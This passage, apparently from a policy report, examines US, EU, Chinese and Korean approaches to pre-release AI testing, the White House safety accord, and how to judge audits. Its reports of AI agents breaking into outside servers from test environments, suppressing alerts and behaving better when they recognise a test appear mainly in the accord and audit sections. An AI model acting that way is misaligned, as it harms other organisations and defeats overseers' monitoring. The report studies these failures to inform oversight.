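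The order to Anthropic makes the threat credible, but the critics have less evidence for the rest of their argument. There is no public case of the government punishing a developer for declining a review, and the 28 messages show officials influencing who gets early access, not blocking a public release. If OpenAI did limit its model in June, whether the company thought it could refuse would matter a great deal, and only the people in those discussions know that.

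A real license would also give developers protections that this review does not. An applicant can usually read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. Once it has the license, it knows it may sell the product. Developers under this review may face some of the pressure of licensing without those protections. After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so that week, but it was right to distinguish the power to block a deployment from the process for using that power.

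Secrecy may also favor large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Start-ups that have not read the rules can't plan a launch around them as their larger competitors can.

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the test were published, attackers could learn which methods worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to do well on it. The government could still publish its procedure without revealing any test questions, including how long a designation takes, what makes an organization a trusted partner and whether a developer can appeal. Protect Democracy asked for the procedure and the participants, and did not ask for the classified benchmark.

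Other critics think the review is too weak. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". The Congressional Research Service listed three ways the review could miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Some members of Congress have proposed mandatory evaluation instead.

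The framework may not cover models that anyone can download. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it covers certain models whose developers do not release their code. Axios reported that open-source models came up in the August meetings, so the rules on them may be less clear-cut. If the framework leaves them out, it omits the models for which a mistaken release is hardest to correct. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in an evening because it ran on computers the company controlled, but nobody can shut off a model already copied to 100,000 other computers.

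The review can be too coercive for some developers and too weak for others. A large US company with government contracts and foreign customers has much more to lose by declining than a foreign developer that gives its model away. The foreign developer's model may be just as useful to an attacker.

Outsiders currently cannot distinguish a review that prevented several serious attacks from one that consisted of a few meetings. They could judge the review better if the government published annual totals showing how many models it tested, how long the tests took, and how often a developer changed or delayed a release as a result. None of these totals would expose the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions.

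### What a cyber review leaves untested

The order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. The framework would therefore not apply to a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI's agreements are broader, so the government may still test such a model if its developer has signed one. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety (for example, making models act in line with human values) toward protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

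Testing a model's capabilities is also different from testing how it will behave. The benchmark might show that a model can break into a server when told to, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July without any such instruction. This happened during internal testing, before any release, so a 30-day review of the finished product would have come too late. Protect Democracy complained that outside evaluators working on this kind of failure can't find out whether the government's framework tests for it.

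The review also does not cover most everyday failures. The NSA has no reason to check whether a model misreads the exclusions in a flood policy, encourages a desperate customer to harm himself, or gives worse answers to people who write in Spanish. An insurer should therefore run its own tests, and should not treat a federal review as evidence that a model is safe to put on its claims line.

Models also change after release. A developer may update a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools, and a model that was poor at hacking in March may be good at it in June with better software around it. CAISI can test released models under its agreements, but the order covers only access before release. The developer's own tests are the ones that matter for nearly all of these risks, so the companies' promises in the September accord to let outside auditors check their work are important.

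## Internal teams, outside auditors and boards under the White House accord

Frontier developers have also promised to let people outside the government check their work. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). xAI is now part of SpaceX (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), so later government statements list SpaceX instead. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

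The accord fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers that companies should set up for frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
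- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems found.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people running the controls and both sets of checkers, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own.

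Several layers of review are better than one only if the reviewers look at different evidence. If the auditor reads the internal team's summaries and the board reads the auditor's, one mistaken summary can get past all of them.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking its promises. It does not provide for government review of the audits or require anyone to publish them. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The administration now has a task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, but the accord gives it no power to demand an audit report or stop a release. A company that falsely told the public it was complying might still face a consumer-protection suit like California's against OpenAI.

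### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
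| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, spend the following summer negotiating what the auditor may see, receive the first report in 2028, and still meet every deadline. The board committee could also hold its January meeting without any audit results, and the companies promised only to "aim" for that meeting.

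The auditor may arrive a month before the company has standards to audit against. A good auditor could point out gaps in a draft, but one that writes the standards or designs the controls will later be judging its own work.

The White House's wording adds to this problem. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the auditor's job is instead to assess whether the company's own controls work. A firm that monitors the models every day becomes one of those controls, so somebody else has to audit it.

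### How to judge an audit

The accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter requirements would probably bring it business. Her questions are still the right ones for an insurer using a developer's audit report to decide whether to trust the developer's model with claims.

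The easiest audit covers only documents. For example, the auditor reads a policy that requires staff to review every serious alert within an hour, and confirms that the policy exists and makes sense. An audit of controls in operation checks whether staff follow the policy. If they ignored 5% of alerts, a random sample of 60 would include at least one ignored alert about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor has to draw the sample, since a company that chose the 60 alerts could leave out the ignored ones.

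Even a perfect sample contains only recorded alerts. OpenAI's agents could suppress alerts, so an auditor there would also have had to stage some forbidden actions and check whether they triggered alerts. Finally, the auditor can test the model itself, for example by checking whether it looks for a way out of a sandbox. Such tests provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they can't replace the checks on the controls because a model that recognizes a test may behave unusually well.

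Accountants already distinguish between how a company's security controls are designed and whether they work. Under SOC 2, a common kind of examination of these controls, a type 1 report covers their design on one date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. According to Desai, the accountants' association AICPA and the AI agent certifier AIUC now combine SOC 2 examinations with quarterly technical tests of agents. A developer that updates its model monthly would still release about three versions between tests, so the report should name the version tested.

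An auditor can truthfully report that a company met a very low standard. If a company requires its alarm to detect half of all escape attempts, an alarm that detects 60% passes. The accord's January deadline concerns "internal" standards, which each company writes for itself. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which would make their audits easier to compare, but the audited companies would still write them. To judge an audit, a reader needs to see the standard and know whether the company fixed it before the test.

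One way to judge an auditor's access is by the Blueprint's conditions, which call for timely, unfiltered access that the developer can't cut off at will. Access that begins three days before launch, and only through the public chat page, doesn't meet those conditions.

But the Blueprint dealt with versions ready for deployment, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, arguing that auditors need deep and secure access to companies' unpublished information. They proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor who spent two weeks with a model can then claim the lowest level without implying that nobody hid anything. Access has to be secure because thieves could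 steal a copy of the model's weights kept at the auditor's office. Auditors can avoid this risk by working on the developer's computers.

The developer will usually pay the auditor. Listed US companies pay for their financial audits too, but independent directors hire the auditor, the company must announce any change of auditor, and the law bars the auditor from designing the client's financial information systems. Frontier developers could adopt all three safeguards by contract. They should also disclose how much of the auditor's income they provide, because a small firm that gets 40% of its revenue from one developer can hardly afford to lose that client.

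Putting the board committee in charge of hiring and dismissal would help, but less at companies where one person controls the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could remove directors who annoy him by backing an auditor.

Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and an insurer, a regulator or a rival's safety team may see nothing. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to publish a summary of the audits of their automated hiring tools. Frontier developers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as how a model escaped. But they could give the board the full report and let the auditor write a public summary of the audit's scope, standard and results, including anything the auditor asked for but did not get.

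The accord requires the company to fix problems found in testing, but doesn't require it to delay release in the meantime. The company should decide beforehand how it will respond to each result, as with the hospital's silent run. It might rule, for example, that agents lose internet access whenever the alarm falls below its standard, and regain it only after the same auditor repeats the test. Desai also stressed that the auditor must be able to stand by a finding the developer disputes. A contract that gives the developer the final edit of the report would prevent that.

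### Two audit opinions

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, hires an auditor and receives this opinion:

> We reviewed Larkfield's safety program for frontier models. In our opinion, its controls are suitably designed and consistent with industry best practice. Larkfield's management cooperated fully with our review.

Every sentence could be true even if the controls had never worked, so an insurer learns only that Larkfield paid for a review. "Suitably designed" suggests that the auditor read documents. The auditor doesn't specify a model version, period, test or standard, and "industry best practice" could mean whatever the other developers do.

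A more useful opinion might read:

> From February 1 to April 30, 2027, we tested the alarm that should detect agents leaving Larkfield's test environments. Larkfield's published standard requires the alarm to detect 90% of attempts and staff to respond within 15 minutes. We staged 200 attempts without warning the staff on duty. The alarm detected 164 (82%), and staff responded in time to 150 of those, so Larkfield did not meet its standard. The alarm missed 31 of the 50 attempts that used a file-sharing tool, and 5 of the other 150. Larkfield has cut off its agents' access to that tool, and we will repeat the test by June 30. We did not test for biological or chemical risks, and Larkfield refused our request for logs from before February. Larkfield's fee was 6% of our yearly income, only its board committee can dismiss us, and we designed none of its controls.

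From this, the insurer can see that staff responded in time to only 75% of all attempts. It can also see that bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because with 200 attempts the alarm's true detection rate is probably between 76% and 87%. Before signing a contract, it can ask for the June results. It can also ask whether its own claims agent would use the file-sharing tool.

The result also depended heavily on the audit's scope. If Larkfield had persuaded the auditor to leave out the file-sharing tool, the alarm would have detected 145 of 150 attempts, or 97%, and passed comfortably.

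A hurried buyer might still prefer a developer with the first opinion because it contains no bad news, which gives developers a reason to commission vague audits. Large customers could weaken this incentive by demanding the same facts from every developer, although Desai warned that audits too expensive for smaller developers would leave part of the market unchecked.

### Whether companies can police themselves

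Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord is too weak because it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December agreement supports his objection, since it set dates but left the content of the standards and the scope of the audits to the companies.

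Wheeler had made the broader argument about an earlier federal policy framework, writing in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." That article disclosed that Google, Amazon and Meta give money to Brookings, so he was later criticizing a pact that two Brookings donors had signed.

Wheeler doesn't reject standards that begin with the companies. In June 2026, AI executives offered the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, a shared system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable. The accord's four layers could fit into such a system. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argued that the accord needs binding enforcement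 or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which researches internet policy, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The administration argues that the companies understand the danger and that rules could hold back a valuable technology. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and promised never to "stifle" AI's growth. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation, including new ways to make models safer.

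Speed is a better argument for the accord. The first deadline comes 93 days after the signing, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. The accord also covers models in training, which the federal pre-release review may examine too late.

The board committee could also be useful. Basu cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety team would give such warnings another way to reach the board, provided the same executives don't edit the reports first.

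The companies' defense is mostly about trust. Zuckerberg spoke of needing to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned." Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious and called the accord only "a start".

To win public confidence, the companies have to publish more than the accord requires. An audit that only directors read may well make a model safer, but it gives an insurer no reason to trust that model over another. By December 31, each company could publish its auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the date of the first report and the terms on which the company can dismiss the auditor. This information wouldn't help an attacker, and it would let outsiders judge the arrangement before the first results arrive.

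## How mandatory pre-release testing works

Under the White House accord, a developer picks its own auditor and writes the standard the auditor will apply. Laws that require testing before release take at least one of those choices away. They come in four designs, which differ mainly in whom the maker has to satisfy before it can sell:

- Under *government approval*, a public agency examines the evidence, and nobody may sell the product until the agency agrees.
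- Under *third-party assessment*, a private organization with government accreditation examines the product and issues a certificate.
- Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its product meets a legal standard and can start selling at once. The government checks afterward.
- Under a *duty to test and file*, the maker runs tests that the government has prescribed and sends the results to an agency.

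People often confuse these designs, and product labels can add to the confusion. The CE mark on a European product may mean that an outside body examined it, or only that the maker signed a declaration. A US company that has "registered with the FDA" has listed its name and products with the agency, but the agency may not have examined them. Even when a product needs government approval, the maker usually runs most of the tests and the agency reviews the results.

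### Government approval: medical AI in the United States

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe approval regulation as a system in which companies must demonstrate through extensive testing and analysis that a product is safe before they may market it. They use aviation, medicine and nuclear power as models for regulating AI. In aviation, the government approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. Software is trivial to copy but changes far more often than aircraft do, so an approval system for AI needs a process for handling updates. The FDA has built one for medical devices.

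The vendor of the hospital's sepsis alert would go through these steps:

1. **Find out whether the software is a medical device.** In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, broadly where a clinician can independently check the basis for each recommendation. Epic released its original sepsis model without FDA clearance.
2. **Determine the risk class.** Class I covers simple products such as bandages, class II covers most diagnostic software, and class III covers products such as pacemakers, whose failure could kill.
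3. **Choose a route.** The choice depends on the risk class and on whether a similar product is already on sale.
4. **Submit the evidence.** If reviewers find gaps they send questions, and the review clock can stop until the vendor answers.
5. **Wait for the decision.** Selling the product before the FDA agrees is illegal.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | FDA's target for its own review time |
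|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar product is already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to that product | 90 days |
| De Novo | The product is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given controls that the FDA sets for the new category | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an outside expert panel |

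The FDA has authorized well over 1,000 devices that use AI, the great majority of them through 510(k) clearance, which requires a new product to be *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on the market. This means that the new product has the same intended use as the older one and is at least as safe and effective. Any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

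The usual evidence for an AI that reads scans is a test on stored images from several hospitals, with a panel of doctors supplying the correct answers. If the AI assists a doctor instead of working alone, the maker may also need a *reader study*, in which the same doctors read the same scans with and without the AI. Clinical trials that follow patients' health are uncommon on this route.

The route can let performance decline over several generations of products. Suppose a cleared alert detects 80% of sepsis cases, and a new product can pass if it is no more than two percentage points worse than the one it is compared with, because a test of reasonable size can't reliably detect a smaller gap. If each vendor compares its product with the previous new one, the fifth could detect only 70% of cases, although no reviewer saw a large drop. A fixed minimum for the whole category would prevent this.

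In April 2024, the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route, which created a category for sepsis software. Other vendors can now seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their products with it. But the ImmunoScore is for patients a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. An alert that watches every patient in the hospital has a different purpose, so its vendor might need a new De Novo request.

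FDA authorization doesn't replace the hospital's own silent run, because reviewers assess the vendor's data, which usually come from other hospitals.

### How a maker can update an approved device

Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness requires a new submission to the FDA. A vendor that retrained its model every six months might spend half its time waiting for FDA review, or keep an outdated model in use to avoid the paperwork.

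Congress dealt with this in December 2022 by creating the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make those changes without seeking authorization again. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan list the specific modifications planned, describe how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

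A plan for the sepsis alert might allow the vendor to retrain the model once a year on new patient records. The vendor would test each new version on 500 recent sepsis cases from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release it only if it detected at least 395. A version that detected 395 would very likely have a true sensitivity above 76%. The vendor would need a new submission to use the alert for children, because a plan can't change what the device is for.

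A good plan also compares each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. If the vendor compares it only with last year's version, small losses can accumulate, as they can along a chain of 510(k) clearances.

A plan lets the hospital learn, before it buys, what the vendor may change. The hospital should ask for a copy of the test criteria and still run its own check after each update.

### Third-party assessment: the EU AI Act

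The EU's AI Act regulates two groups of *high-risk* systems. The first is systems with listed uses, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The second is AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, or is itself such a product, when the product's own safety law requires an outside assessment.

The developer of a high-risk system has to do the following:

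1. **Manage risks.** The developer identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It removes what it can through design, adds safeguards for what is left, and gives users information and training. This work continues for as long as the system is in use.
2. **Test the system before sale.** The developer has to fix its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, much as the hospital fixed its 92 cases out of 119.
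3. **Prepare the system and its documents.** The system needs suitable training data, automatic logs, instructions, and a way for people to oversee and stop it. The technical file has to show how it meets each requirement.
4. **Complete a conformity assessment.** The developer or an outside body checks the system, its documents and the developer's quality procedures against the law.
5. **Declare conformity.** The developer signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and, for most listed uses, registers the system in an EU database.
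6. **Monitor the system after sale.** The developer collects performance data under a written plan, reports serious incidents and corrects faults. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the developer planned the change and documented it in the original one. This works much like the FDA's change plans.

The outside body in step 4 is called a *notified body*. It is usually a private company that a national authority has designated after checking its competence and independence. The developer pays it. The notified body examines the developer's quality procedures and technical file, can ask for training data, and can run its own tests if the developer's are not convincing. The developer can't sell the system without the notified body's certificate. Certificates last four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, and the developer can apply to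 renew them.

Most listed uses never reach a notified body:

| Use | Who does the assessment | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance or emotion recognition | The developer if it fully applies official EU technical standards; otherwise a notified body, or a public authority for police and migration uses | December 2, 2027 |
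| Medical devices, lifts and other products that need an outside assessment | Usually a notified body, under the product's own safety law | August 2, 2028 |

The act requires third-party assessment for a medical AI, but its process for a tool that ranks job applicants is closer to self-certification. The tool's developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the result. The NIST framework similarly lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, but under the act a European authority can demand the tool's documentation, order the tool off the market and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

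A developer can also argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence a decision. The developer has to document its reasons and can't use this exception if the system profiles people. US agencies can similarly argue that an output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Like the US test, the European exception leaves room for understating a system's role to avoid the requirements.

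In Europe, the hospital's sepsis alert would probably count as a medical device that a notified body must assess. The insurer's chatbot for flood claims would probably not be high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not flood claims. The insurer would therefore mainly have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

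### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, though many articles still give the original start date of August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline, and moved the duties for listed uses to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review. The date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The act therefore takes full effect in 2028, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline confirms.

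One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, so developers had no official standard to check themselves against.

The EU's AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's machinery regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements through the machinery rules, which makers of factory robots will need to follow.

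The delay also creates a loophole for older systems. Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally fall under them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities have their own deadline. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A buyer of such a tool should ask for the documents the law would have required if it had launched a month later.

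The amendments did not suspend the rest of the act. Two additional bans took effect on December 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must still notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval to release a model. The EU's AI Office supervises them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expanded its enforcement role.

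### Self-certification: road vehicles in the United States

Under a 1966 US law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. New cars don't need approval from a federal official before they go on sale.

The law requires these standards to be objective, so each one comes with a test that anyone with the right equipment can repeat. For example, NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires, among other things, that a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 50 miles per hour brake by itself and avoid touching it. The rule originally gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

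A manufacturer may rely on track tests, simulation or engineering analysis, as long as it takes reasonable care. It then attaches a permanent label to each car and can sell the car that day. NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers and runs the official tests. If a car fails, or if an investigation finds a safety defect that no standard covers, the manufacturer must notify owners and repair the cars for free, and it can also face civil penalties.

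This system causes almost no delay, but customers may be driving a faulty product before anyone outside the company tests it. If a manufacturer sells 20,000 cars a month and NHTSA first tests the car six months after launch, 120,000 cars may need repair. Testing after sale is tolerable when the fault is rare and easy to fix, but it would be a poor way to check a downloadable AI model, because nobody can recall the copies.

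Self-certification also covers only what the federal standards cover, which is equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The standards were written for cars with human drivers and don't test whether software drives well. A company can honestly certify a driverless car without showing the federal government how the car behaves near a closed freeway lane. States have filled part of this gap, as California did with the permits it used to take Waymo's cars off its freeways.

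An objective test for good driving is hard to write. A regulator can test on a track whether a car stops before touching the one ahead, but not whether it responds sensibly to a highway patrol officer. Requiring language model developers to self-certify would raise the same problem, because the law would first need a measurable standard for behavior such as staying inside a sandbox.

### A duty to test and file: public chatbots in China

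China has required security assessments of public generative AI services since August 2023. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Tools used only within a company are exempt.

The developer starts by assembling banks of test questions and running the tests, either itself or through an outside firm. A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, sets the numbers:

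| Type of question | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks include threats to state power and "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Developers must also check their training data. In a human review of 4,000 randomly drawn items, at least 96% must be acceptable.

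The developer then files its self-assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and other documents with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the file and usually test the service with their own questions. The provincial office passes the case to the national regulator, which issues a filing number that the service must display. An app built on a model that already has a number goes through a simpler registration, which the insurer would probably use for its claims chatbot. After launch, the developer should update its question banks at least monthly.

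A public service can't lawfully launch until its developer completes a procedure called a filing. Officials can send the developer back to fix problems as often as they like, so in practice a filing is close to government approval. The rules set no overall deadline for a decision, and developers have often waited months.

The test sensibly requires a service to answer ordinary questions, because a developer could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. A set of harmless questions about claims would protect the insurer against the same problem.

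The pass marks are less strict than they look, because a service that refuses 95% of forbidden questions still answers one in 20. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 such questions has about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%).

Developers can also pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and 89% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. On one random sample of 1,000 questions, the chatbot has about a 17% chance of passing. If the developer draws up to five samples and submits the best result, the chance rises to about 60%. The regulator's own questions provide some protection against this, and requiring developers to report every test they run would help further.

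These tests assess the content a service produces, so a chatbot could pass all of them and still be able to break into a hospital's computers. Executive Order 14409 deals almost entirely with this kind of hacking ability.

### South Korea's duties for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It defines "high-impact AI" by field of use, including health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. Developers and businesses that use AI in their services must decide whether a system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it does, they must tell users about it, make a risk management plan, arrange human oversight, explain results as far as technically possible, and keep records.

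The act asks companies to make an effort to assess a system's impact on people's rights, but it doesn't set a pass mark or require approval before release. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For now, the act mostly requires companies to organize and document their safety work, and it is much weaker than the EU's rules.

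### Bills in the US Congress

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires frontier models to be tested before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy, a policy consultant, points out that an executive order can't create new mandatory rules or penalties unless it enforces powers Congress has already granted. Mark and Scher likewise conclude that an approval system would need a new statute. They think such a system could probably survive a free-speech challenge if developers get proper procedural safeguards, and they see slow rulemaking as a larger obstacle.

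Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has tried twice in 2026 to make early access mandatory. In July he introduced the Secure AI Act, S.5061. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the NSA a covered model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. The NSA would send the developer guidance, which the developer would be free to ignore. Release wouldn't depend on the NSA finishing its tests.

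A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a warning and seven days to comply. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the minimum fine would cost it less than 0.4% of its revenue. A court would need to set the fine well above the minimum to deter a large developer.

The Secure AI Act would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The bill text also applies this to systems that combine several models (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), so it would cover a group of agents that are dangerous only when they work together.

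Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases. A developer that gave the government a model on March 1 could release it on March 22 under the Secure AI Act, but not until April 15 under the later bill.

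On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the later bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, so the request failed without a vote on the bill. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would continue to press for it.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by the same day. Two weeks earlier, Senate negotiators had wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care and the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

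An older bipartisan bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), would have the Energy Department set up a mandatory testing program within 90 days of becoming law. Its sponsors are Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, ten times Warner's. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 as the latest action. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

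### The December bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would evaluate the models | Main difference | Status in early December 2026 |
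|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding federal safety standards, and testing before internal use as well as release | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A license before any release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced its introduction on December 3 |
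| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, leads it; her earlier Republican partner has not formally joined |

Schiff's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, presents the MONITOR Act as part of a larger package. Under the act, an independent organization would assess the model, but the developer would still need the government's approval.

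The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. The first version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Trahan's partner on that version was Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, whose office explained that it would also have created a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, which may make it harder to win back Republicans who wanted one national rule.

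The SAFE AI Act would come closest to covering incidents like OpenAI's in July, because it would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment, so the evaluators would need to supervise the tests as well as the finished model.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable if their models, acting without instruction, harmed outsiders. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues called this delay the draft's biggest problem. But a new agency that opened with untrained evaluators and no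 written standard could easily approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

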